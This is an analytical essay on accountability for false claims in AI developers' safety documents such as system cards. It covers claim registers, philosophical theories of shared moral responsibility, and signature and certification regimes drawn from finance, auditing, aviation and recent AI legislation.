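Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the assessment of a model's risks ends with a formal decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company releases a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This procedure is closer to approving a text than OpenAI's, because the body approves a written argument. But the public mostly sees model cards and reports under the framework, and approval of the safety case does not show that anyone checked those documents against it.

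Less is clear about Meta and xAI. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, neither company had documented a post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Meta has since changed its policy. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and is the place to start when tracing a recent claim by the company.

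### What an approver can vouch for

Suppose a document contains 200 claims, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two are wrong. For a 95% chance that the whole document is correct, the error rate would have to fall from one claim in 100 to about one in 3,900.

If reviewers catch and correct nine errors in ten, the chance that the document has no errors rises from 13% to 82%. A spot check helps much less. If two of the 200 claims are wrong and an approver checks 20 at random, the approver will miss both errors about 81% of the time.

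Real claims are not independent, since many rely on the same test or description of a safeguard. Suppose the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. If each group has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a document with no wrong claims is again 82%. The average number of wrong claims is still two, but they now come ten at a time. So it makes sense to check the set-up of a test before each of its scores.

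Nobody who approves a document this long can honestly promise that every sentence in it is true. For example, an approver usually can't know first-hand that someone copied a score correctly or that a filter runs on every chat. They can vouch that they read the report and the objections to it, that the conclusion follows from the evidence they saw, and that they know of nothing false or missing. They can also confirm that particular people checked the claims on which the decision depends. If there are ten such claims, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%, and the approver may have time to go through them personally. In some other fields, the law still requires a named person to certify the whole document.

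Approving a model's release is a different judgement from approving its card. An executive could reasonably approve a release despite a wrong benchmark score in the card, if the score had no bearing on safety. Releasing a model could also be a mistake even if its card is accurate. A record marked only "approved" does not show whether the executive considered the card's accuracy, the decision to release, or both.

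### A register of claims

A developer could track all this in a claim register, with one entry for each important claim in a document. The example below is invented.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence and where it appears | "Filters screen all chats for help with biological weapons, except those of 12 approved laboratories." System card, safeguards chapter |
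| Evidence | The test or log that supports it, the model version, and anything left out | Log of all traffic for June 1–7, by product and type of user; release version; nothing left out |
| Owner | A named person who knows the system and keeps the entry up to date | The engineer in charge of the filters |
| Reviewer | A named person from another team, and what they checked | A security analyst, who compared the log with a full list of products and user groups |
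| Date | When the evidence was collected and when the reviewer checked it | Collected June 7, checked June 10 |
| Lapses when | The event or date after which nobody should repeat the claim without a new check | A new exemption, product or model version, or September 10 at the latest |

The evidence has to match the claim. Anthropic's February sentence about its classifiers, for example, needed evidence of which chats the classifiers covered as well as how accurate they were. If someone had compared a list of all users with a list of filtered traffic, they might have found the contractors' chats.

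The last field is for claims that may have gone out of date. A drafter who copies a paragraph from an old system card would find that its entry had lapsed and would have to ask the owner for a new check. OpenAI already does something similar for whole models. When it accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether the model report needs an update. A register would apply the same idea to individual sentences. It would also help Anthropic keep its promise to report departures from the safeguards it has described, since no one can notice a departure without knowing what the company said.

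Keeping hundreds of entries up to date would be laborious, so a developer might begin with the claims that a release decision depends on. Busy staff could renew an entry by changing the date without rechecking the evidence, so the reviewer should record what they checked. Most of the evidence could stay confidential. If the developer published only the claims, their dates and the conditions under which each claim lapses, outsiders could at least tell whether it still stood by a description written months earlier.

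## Dividing responsibility among the people involved

A claim register would record who owned a false sentence and who reviewed it, but it would not settle how much blame each deserves, or whether a manager who gave them two days for the job deserves more. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in different ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

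People often blame whoever is in charge, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging each official on what they caused and whether they acted freely. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) states the usual conditions: people are responsible for an outcome insofar as something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.

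More people meet these conditions than one might expect. Only a few people can have cut a particular exemption from a draft, even if it is hard to say who caused "the public to be misled about safeguards". Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Thompson argues that an executive need not foresee a particular employee's mistake to be responsible for it, because some kinds of mistake are so common that any competent official should guard against them. Losing a caveat while shortening a draft is surely one of them.

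The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a debate over whether people are to blame only if they were aware that they were acting wrongly, or also if they could have been aware. A drafter who never wondered whether the filters had exceptions is not to blame on the first view but may be on the second. Even on the first view, a drafter who knew they ought to check and decided not to is to blame for that decision.

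Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also hold that a person is responsible only if they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They imagine a driver who surrenders a car to an armed carjacker, who then uses it in a bank robbery. The driver could have refused, but nobody could reasonably demand that. An employee who stays quiet because a manager has threatened dismissal has a similar, if weaker, excuse. An employee who stays quiet only to avoid annoying a colleague does not have that excuse, especially if the company has an anonymous reporting channel like Anthropic's.

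### Three reviewers who all stay silent

Suppose a draft system card includes the sentence "Filters screen every chat." Three reviewers, A, B and C, know that this is false. The developer publishes the sentence unless at least two of them object, and none of them does. If A alone had objected, the developer would still have published the sentence, and the same is true of B and C.

On a difference-making test, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have changed it by acting differently. No single reviewer could have stopped the sentence, so the test clears all three, although any two of them together could have stopped it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, points out that the test also clears every voter when a majority wins by more than one or two votes, even if they all knowingly and wholeheartedly supported the decision.

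Under a contribution test, a person contributed to an outcome if their conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it. Legal theorists call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Braham and van Hees give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it, so no one walker's help was essential, but all three contributed to the rescue.

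In the review, the sentence is published if any two of the three reviewers stay silent, because the third cannot block it alone. Silence from A and B is therefore enough, but B's silence without A's would not be, since A and C could then both have objected. So A contributed to publication, and by the same reasoning so did B and C.

Braham and van Hees blame A only if A contributed and had a reasonable alternative with a better chance of not contributing. B and C can act in four ways: both stay silent, only B objects, only C objects, or both object. If A stays silent, A contributes to publication in the first three cases but not in the fourth, where B and C block the sentence. If A objects, A does not contribute in any case. Braham and van Hees count the cases in which A does not contribute and call this number the avoidance potential. It is one for silence and four for objecting, so A is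 responsible if A could reasonably have been expected to object. The same is true of B and C.

A might reply that B and C were never going to object. If that was certain, only the first case counts, where silence scores zero and objecting scores one, so the verdict is the same. Braham and van Hees give the example of two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. The first sniper cannot save the victim, because the second will shoot anyway, but can avoid being one of the killers.

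In practice, A could rarely be so certain. If B and C each had an independent 20% chance of objecting, there was a 32% chance that exactly one of them would, which would have made A's objection decisive. Even if only A had objected, B or C could then have stopped the sentence by joining in.

Under a complicity test, people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds this view, according to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. One of his main examples is the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz treats every airman who took part as accountable in some form, but argues that the right response depends on each person's position and relation to the victims.

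On this test, A, B and C are complicit if they intentionally took part in publishing a sentence they knew to be false. Their silence counts as taking part because it was their job to object. Criminal law can be narrower. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, someone who fails to prevent a crime is an accomplice only if they had a legal duty to prevent it and meant to further it, so a reviewer who stayed silent only to finish work sooner would not be an accomplice.

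Complicity can also cover people who contributed nothing to the wrong. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) discusses US government lawyers whose memos defended abusive interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memos, and some may have happened before them, but Kutz still considers the lawyers morally tainted. Similarly, a company lawyer who knowingly defends a false claim after publication did not help to publish it but may still be complicit. Kutz is answering the legal philosopher John Gardner, who insists that accomplices do make a difference to the wrong.

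The table below assumes that all three reviewers knew the sentence was false and could reasonably have objected.

| Test | If nobody objects | If only A objects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-making | Nobody is responsible | B and C are responsible |
| Contribution | A, B and C are responsible | B and C are responsible |
| Complicity | A, B and C are responsible | B and C are responsible, and perhaps A too if A then helps to publish the card |

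If the reviewers had believed the sentence, they would still have contributed to its publication, but they would not have taken part in a deception. They could be blamed only for failing to check it.

The difference-making test is a poor guide to blame. A developer could clear a panel of silent reviewers by requiring two objections instead of one to block a claim, because no single reviewer's objection would then have changed the outcome. The contribution test includes too many people. If a plant dies because a neighbour forgot to water it, the Queen of England also counts as a contributor, since she didn't water it either. Braham and van Hees answer that choosing whose conduct to examine is already a moral decision. Any employee who receives a risk report could object to a false sentence in it, but whether their silence matters depends on whether it was their job to check that sentence,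 which no causal test can settle.

### Whether a false claim can be nobody's fault

Blame is harder to place when everyone seems to have acted reasonably. A responsibility gap occurs when an organisation does wrong but no individual meets the conditions for blame. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, but no one bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the harm. Gaps can also be partial. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible case in which individuals were responsible, but not for all the damage.

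List's co-author Philip Pettit argues that a voting procedure can leave no individual responsible for the result. In the discursive dilemma, workers vote on separate questions, and the majority answers can commit them to a pay cut they all oppose. If their spouses complain, each worker can reply that they were against the cut and could not have foreseen the effect of the procedure. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group. Safety reviewers could give the same reply if their votes on separate questions committed them to a safety claim they all opposed.

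Braham and van Hees object that Pettit leaves out what else the workers could have done. Any worker could have avoided contributing to the pay cut by voting no on every question. Whether a worker is to blame therefore depends on whether we can reasonably expect people to vote against their beliefs. In the 2009 paper, they leave this open, noting that we may be reluctant to expect it of experts judging facts. In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, they call voting this way a reasonable alternative, which leaves no gap in responsibility. In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2023), Moen similarly argues that members control a group's attitudes through strategic behaviour and are therefore responsible for what the group does.

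Strategic voting is a bad option for safety reviewers because calling good safeguards inadequate in order to block a release would make the record less reliable. It would be better for each reviewer to say openly that the model is unsafe and ask for a vote on that question. If the rules do not allow this, some of the blame belongs to the people who wrote the rules, or who noticed the defect and tolerated it. Braham and van Hees also point out that a committee member who voted against a decision may share responsibility for it because they agreed to join the committee.

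Thompson warns, however, that an organisation's structure usually results from many people's decisions over a long time, so looking for its designers can bring back the original problem. Some people may have known about a defect but lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though often they should have.

There are also real gaps, where no one is to blame for a bad outcome. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where, and guess different places. Neither had a better option. Similarly, two reviewers might each have time to check only one of two chapters and happen to choose the same one, so that an error in the other gets through. If they couldn't consult each other, neither is to blame. In a company, though, they could normally have asked, and a manager could have assigned the chapters.

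*Voids or Fragmentation* proves a result about any system of shared decisions. If at least three outcomes are possible and no single person can force whichever one they want, some combination of choices will either leave nobody responsible for some aspect of the outcome or make different people responsible for different aspects of it. Braham and van Hees would rather accept divided responsibility than gaps, but they note that it encourages arguments about whose part was worse. Dividing responsibility for a false safety claim is often accurate, since one person may answer for a wrong number and another for a missing caveat.

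### What each person can fairly be blamed for

According to List, individuals who act knowingly and voluntarily can share responsibility for what a group does by carrying out its decisions, authorising them, or designing the organisation. A system card might say that filters screen all chats, although they have never run on contractors' chats.

The evaluator, who tested the filters only on customers' chats, is responsible for running the test properly and recording what it left out. If they wrote "customers only" beside the result, they are not to blame when someone later changes this to "all chats", unless they see the new wording and don't object. If they passed on the percentage without that note, they share the blame for the mistake.

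The drafter chose the word "all". If they asked the engineer who runs the filters and got a clear but wrong answer, they had good reason to believe it, and the engineer has more to explain. If they wrote the sentence without asking, or copied it from an earlier card, they are hard to excuse, because a single message might have prevented the error.

A reviewer who suspected a problem and said nothing is more to blame than one who read the sentence carefully and missed it. The scope of the review matters too. A biologist the company asked to check only the chapter on viruses did nothing wrong by overlooking a sentence about filters, but should have said which chapters they had not checked. Otherwise, people may take the biologist's silence as approval of the whole card.

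The approver should at least ask who checked the claims the release depends on. Failing to ask is a fault even if the answer would have been reassuring, though in that case the failure did not cause the false claim. An approver who finds an unanswered objection in the file and goes ahead anyway is much more to blame than one who failed to ask, and more to blame than the reviewer who raised the objection.

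The executive who set the deadline may be at fault even without having seen the claim. Setting a tight deadline becomes a fault if the executive knew, or should have realised, that staff could not finish the checks in time, and neither allowed more time nor cut the unchecked claims. A reviewer with two hours for 200 pages also has a better excuse for missing an error than one with two weeks. Whether the executive is personally liable under the law is a separate question.

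Boards rarely see the individual sentences in a company's safety claims, so their main duty is to make sure that someone checks the company's descriptions of its safeguards against the systems themselves. A board that has never heard of a problem may have some excuse for not setting up this check. That excuse is much weaker after one false description has come to light, and a board that still changes nothing shares the blame for the next one.

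One person's blame does not automatically reduce another's. Braham and van Hees do not try to divide responsibility into shares, and their test shows only that someone bears some of it. A drafter who did not bother to ask cannot use the deadline as an excuse if asking would have taken a minute.

### Blaming the company as well

List argues that a company can bear responsibility beyond that of its members if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls its own choices. A developer that can assess a model's risks and hold back its release plausibly qualifies. List does not infer a company's responsibility merely from a gap in individual responsibility. If an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody did anything wrong, there may be no responsibility to assign.

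*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* rejects corporate moral responsibility altogether, on the grounds that anything useful it achieves can be achieved without it and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society. A more specific objection is that blaming a company punishes the innocent. Thompson accepts that when people hold an organisation responsible, its members bear many of the consequences. After a fine, shareholders can lose money and employees can lose their jobs, even if they had nothing to do with the false claim.

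On List's view, a group's responsibility does not automatically pass to its members, so a customer who justifiably blames a developer has no reason to treat its receptionist as guilty. Some remedies, such as publishing a correction or adding a check, also place very little burden on innocent people.

Compensation costs the shareholders money. But if the company does not pay, the people who relied on the false claim bear the loss, and they are at least as innocent as the shareholders, who stood to profit if the claim attracted customers. This argument supports compensation, but a larger fine would need another reason, such as deterring other developers.

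Thompson does not object to penalising organisations, but warns against holding only the organisation responsible, because then all its members are equally to blame or all are excused. The official commission on the September 2001 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson argues that this left reformers unable to tell which posts needed to change. A developer that attributes a false claim only to "a process failure" creates the same problem.

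Thompson recommends that investigators separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. The organisation should then appoint named overseers to monitor that structure and change it or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this duty, people will know whom to blame for a failure, even if many others contributed to it.

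## Naming a person who answers for the document

Thompson's overseers would answer for how an organisation works. The usual proposal for unsigned safety claims is an accountable signatory, a named person who must answer for a whole document, including parts that others wrote. If a system card contains the false claim that filters screen all chats, readers would know whom to ask, and the signatory could not excuse the error by saying that the safeguards team wrote that chapter.

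The effect of naming a person to answer for the document depends on what that person attests, whether others sign too, and what happens if the statement is false. Other fields have tried several versions, some of which seem to have improved the documents a little. At least one led to false confidence in an aircraft that later caught fire.

### What the signature means

A signatory could attest that the document is true, that they believe it after reasonable inquiry, or that the company followed its review procedure. Suppose a card says "Filters screen all chats", but the filters skip contractors' chats, even though the company completed every step of its review procedure. The table shows whether each attestation would be accurate.

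| What the signatory did | "The card is true" | "I believe it after reasonable inquiry" | "We followed our procedure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the engineer in charge, who gave a convincing but wrong answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asked nobody | No | No | Yes |
| Knew about the contractors' chats | No | No | Yes |

The first attestation makes a careful signatory answer for other people's mistakes. That may be acceptable if the only consequence is publishing a correction, but not if it is prison. A signatory could truthfully sign the third while knowing the card is false. Only the second separates a careful signatory from a careless or dishonest one, though people could still disagree about how much inquiry is reasonable.

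Medical journals have considered whether one person or several should answer for a paper. *When Authorship Fails* (Rennie, Yank and Emanuel, 1997) proposed that papers list what each contributor did and name one or more guarantors who answer for the whole. *The BMJ* asks for a guarantor who accepts full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. A statistician therefore doesn't have to vouch for a paper's chemistry, but does have to make sure that someone investigates an error reported in the chemistry.

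A system card needs both kinds of signature, because some errors are visible only when chapters are compared. The evaluator can truthfully sign a chapter saying that the filters caught 99% of dangerous requests in customers' chats. The safeguards team can sign a chapter that describes the filters and cites the 99%. If the second chapter doesn't say that the figure is for customers' chats, only someone who reads both will notice the omission.

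### Chief executives who certify their accounts

The best-known signature rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302 (U.S. Code, 2010) requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that the accounts fairly present the company's finances, and that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading.

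Executives could otherwise avoid responsibility under the phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" by taking care to know nothing. Section 302 therefore makes the same two officers responsible for internal controls, which they must design so that important information reaches them. They must evaluate those controls within the 90 days before the report and publish their conclusions. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. An AI executive under a similar rule would have to show that news of the contractors' chats could have reached them.

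Under section 304, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, the two officers must repay their bonuses and their profits on the company's shares for the 12 months after the faulty report. Section 906 requires a separate certificate, backed by criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

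Prosecutors soon found that these cases were hard to win. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, of every charge, including false certification, even though several of the company's financial executives had pleaded guilty. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reports that many lawyers had considered the Scrushy case ideal.

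Civil enforcement has been rare too. Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, in *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), count fewer than two dozen certification cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, between 2020 and 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. Most certification cases involved small companies, and the certification charge was usually added to a fraud case. The Steinbergs read section 302 as covering negligence as well as deliberate falsehood, but the SEC has never brought a case solely over a negligent certificate.

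It is harder to establish whether certification made company reports more accurate. Shortly before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of large companies to certify their recent accounts, most by August 14, 2002. Bhattacharya and colleagues studied 688 of these companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and found no significant share-price reaction to certifying or failing to certify. Hirtle (2003) looked only at 42 banking groups, whose finances are hard for outsiders to judge, in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*. Their shares rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points more than expected on the day they certified, mainly because of those that certified before the deadline.

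AI developers are probably more like the banks, since outsiders can see little of what happens inside them. But a rise in share price shows only that investors were reassured, whether or not they had good reason to be. Nearly every company certified, and most of the few that did not were already known to be in trouble.

A study from India comes closer to measuring accuracy. Managers sometimes raise a reported profit from 19.8 million to 20.1 million because the higher figure looks much better, which leaves too many zeros and too few nines as the second digit. Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, checked the profits of 4,128 companies for this pattern in the two years before and after a 2013 law required executives to certify annual accounts. The pattern largely disappeared from annual profits but not from quarterly ones, which nobody had to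 certify. The comparison is useful, but the same law changed other company rules, some of which may also have affected annual accounts.

### When the signatures spread downwards

Executives who have to certify a long report tend to ask others to sign for their parts of it. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require these sub-certifications, but they are now routine. EY's *How sub-certification can strengthen disclosure governance* found that nearly all of 102 listed companies collected them every quarter. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reports on an earlier survey of about 100 companies, in which the most common number of signers was 11 to 20, but 19% of the companies had more than 50.

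These signatures can help if each comes from someone who knows the system, but they can also bring back the problem of many hands. Stephen Poss, a lawyer whom Compliance Week interviewed, described executives who think they can safely sign if they have a stack of sub-certifications. Each junior signatory, meanwhile, may assume that the executive will check the whole document.

A signature can discourage other people from speaking up. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants considered a case where a superior had committed fraud. Participants felt less personal responsibility to report the fraud, and were less inclined to do so, when the superior had also signed a certificate that there was no fraud. They were responding to a scenario and had no job to lose, so the size of the effect in a real company is uncertain.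 An AI developer that collects signatures for each chapter should still tell staff that a colleague's signature does not relieve them of the responsibility to raise doubts.

### Auditors who sign their own names

Auditing offers a cleaner test, because some countries began to require the name of the person in charge while audits otherwise stayed much the same. The UK has required the partner who leads an audit to sign the report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the year before the change with the year after. After the change, companies reported fewer unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulation, and were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target. Auditors published reservations about the accounts more often and charged higher fees.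 Comparisons with companies in the US and other European countries generally supported the conclusion that audits had improved.

The US chose a weaker rule. Since January 31, 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner, but in a separate form due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits and higher fees in the rule's first year.

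Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, asked whether audits would have improved without the new rule. Some companies had already identified their audit partner at shareholder meetings and posted the recordings or transcripts online, so the rule should have changed little for them. The researchers subtracted the change in audit quality at these companies from the change at companies whose partners the public could now identify for the first time. If both groups improved by the same amount, the improvement could not be credited to the rule. They made a second comparison with companies whose audit reports came out just before the rule took effect.

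The study found no statistically significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies newly covered by the rule became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Their audit fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named partners, but not relative to the other comparison group. The study covers only the first few months, so it could have missed a small benefit.

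The British and American results can both be right. A British partner signs the report that investors read, while an American partner's name appears on a separate form that few of them will look up. American auditors also faced a greater threat of lawsuits before the change, so they may have had less room to improve. But even signing the report itself does not reliably improve audits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of a similar rule in the Netherlands that found no substantial change in quality.

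The body that regulates American auditors had wanted partners to sign, partly because it thought signing would make them feel more accountable. A famous paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, seemed to support that idea. It reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. In its largest test, an insurer's customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, which could raise their premiums. Government agencies began to move the signature line to the top of their forms.

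The same researchers and two colleagues then tried to repeat the result. In *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), they found no effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a close repeat of one original experiment with 1,235. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

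The experiments compared two places to sign a form, so their failure does not show that signatures are useless. But anyone proposing a signatory for AI safety documents should be wary of the argument that signing makes people honest. It is safer to rely on what the signatory has to do before signing.

### Responsibility for an area of work

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes individuals responsible for areas of a bank's work rather than for a document. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Since 2016, regulators have had to approve the most senior people at each bank. Each of these people has a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to fulfil them, and the bank must keep a map of who is responsible for what. The regime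 later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

If a claim about filters were false, such a map would identify the executive responsible for the filters, even if nobody had signed the system card. That executive would then have to show what they did to keep the filters running and the company's description of the filters accurate. This duty would continue in the months after publication, when a signature on the card may already be out of date.

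The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, assessed the regime favourably in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms it surveyed, and 94% of the senior managers, saw a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, firms gave these opinions to their own supervisor, and Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the institutions concerned.

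Punishment has been rare here too. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, firms notified the regulator of only 16 breaches of conduct rules by senior managers in about four and a half years, when there were around 7,850 approved managers. In the best-known case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify a whistleblower, which cost him £1.1 million in 2018. The journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised there had been so few other cases. There may be few because managers behave better when they know what they will have to answer for, or because regulators and firms don't look very hard.

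Firms must also certify every year that many employees below the top level are fit for their jobs, which can mean thousands of assessments. This seems to be the least successful part of the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents called the certificate a formality. The British government plans to remove this requirement from the statute and let the regulators design something lighter, as part of an effort to halve the burden of the whole regime. The duties of senior managers will remain. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) explains that regulators made the first changes in April under their existing powers, but the rest depend on new legislation.

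### A safety case that people signed without reading

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify such dangers. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the best chance to discover design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet it gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry's project team signed off without reading them carefully. Haddon-Cave thought that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod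 was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years.

An AI developer's staff can easily make the same assumption about a new model if the last five caused no disaster. Any signatory could have found the open hazards by reading the reports, but the approval process did not require signatories to show that they had read them. Approval by three organisations made the safety case look much better tested than it was.

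Haddon-Cave criticised individuals by name and recommended clearer personal duties for aircraft safety. Senior officers in the British armed forces now serve as "duty holders", who answer personally for the safety of the flying under their command.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw a similar warning from Japan's nuclear industry. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking knowledge they found uncomfortable. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document their safety decisions, including the trade-offs and the reasons for them. The Nimrod signatories would have found it much harder to sign if they had been required to write down how they dealt with each open hazard.

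### What AI laws require

California came close to requiring a personal signature in 2024. A bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, and an early version would have made them submit it under penalty of perjury. Perjury in California requires someone to wilfully state that information is true while knowing it is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. Convictions are also rare because intent is difficult to prove. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) makes these points in reply to opponents who wrongly warned that developers could go to jail for failing to predict how someone would misuse their software.

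Legislators replaced the perjury provision with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings suggests this may have made little practical difference. The final text still required an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

Neither version would have done much about carelessness. If nobody had checked whether the filters screened every chat, and the officer sincerely believed they did, the statement would not have been perjury, and it probably would not have been a lie under the civil rule either.

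California's current law, SB 53, places its duties and fines on the developer and requires no personal certification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also puts its main duties on the company. However, the state's Department of Financial Services, which will house the office that oversees the Act, already requires personal signatures under its cybersecurity rules. Every year, the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security at each financial firm it regulates must sign one of two statements. One certifies that the firm materially complied with the rules. The other acknowledges that it did not and describes the failures, so a signatory who doubts that the firm complied does not have to certify that it did.

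The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility by role. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a company must assign four tasks for severe risks: overseeing how it manages them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Oversight could go to a board committee and assurance to the head of internal audit. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, also manage the risk. At least one executive who does not run such activities must support and monitor them.

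The separation is useful because an executive who wants to release a model has a reason not to look for errors in its card. But none of these people has to certify that a published report is accurate, so the company could fill all four roles properly and still leave it unclear who should have noticed a false sentence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be an obvious signatory, but since the officer also approves releases, someone independent of that decision should check the evidence or sign as well.

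### Scapegoats, ceremonies and cautious wording

The most common worry is that a company will use the signatory as a scapegoat. A developer could give the job to a mid-level safety researcher, set the release date without consulting them, and dismiss them when a claim turns out to be false. The signatory therefore needs to be senior enough to delay publication, with access to the evidence and enough time to read it. The company should remain liable, and the claim register should still show who supplied each claim. Most of the people the PRA consulted thought that individual and board responsibility could work together.

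Research on Sarbanes-Oxley suggests the opposite danger, that formal compliance will protect the people at the top. In *The certification effect of new legislation*, Pozner, Mohliver and Moore (2023) compared companies temporarily exempt from one of the Act's main provisions with companies under the full rules. After the Act, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive when they had to restate their accounts, while companies under the full rules became 26% less likely. Pozner and colleagues think meeting strict rules made a company look respectable, which reduced the pressure to act. The exemption did not isolate the effect of signatures, but a board should not treat a signed card as proof that the signatory did the job.

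Signing can also become a ceremony, as it did with the Nimrod. Asking for more signatures makes this worse. It would help more to publish what the signatory did, for example:

> I have read this card. For each claim in the annex, I examined the evidence or questioned the person named beside it. Apart from the doubts I list below, I know of no important statement that is false and no omission that would change a reader's view of the risks.

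The annex might list the ten or twenty claims that the decision to release the model depends on. An auditor could pick three and ask to see the signatory's notes on them. A signatory who had read nothing would have to lie about something specific, and the auditor could catch the lie without knowing whether the model was dangerous. The statement should have a date, because the signatory cannot vouch for later changes.

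The hardest objection to answer is that people who fear punishment will write less, or write more vaguely. A drafter might replace "filters screen all chats except those of 12 approved laboratories" with "we apply filters where appropriate". The second version is much safer to sign but almost useless to a reader. Audit firms made a related argument against naming partners, warning that partners worried about lawsuits would avoid difficult judgements and carry out unnecessary checks.

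British auditors published more reservations after they began to sign, which is mildly encouraging here. But auditors write about another company's accounts, and a reservation protects them if those accounts turn out to be wrong. An AI executive who admits a gap in the safeguards may delay their own product.

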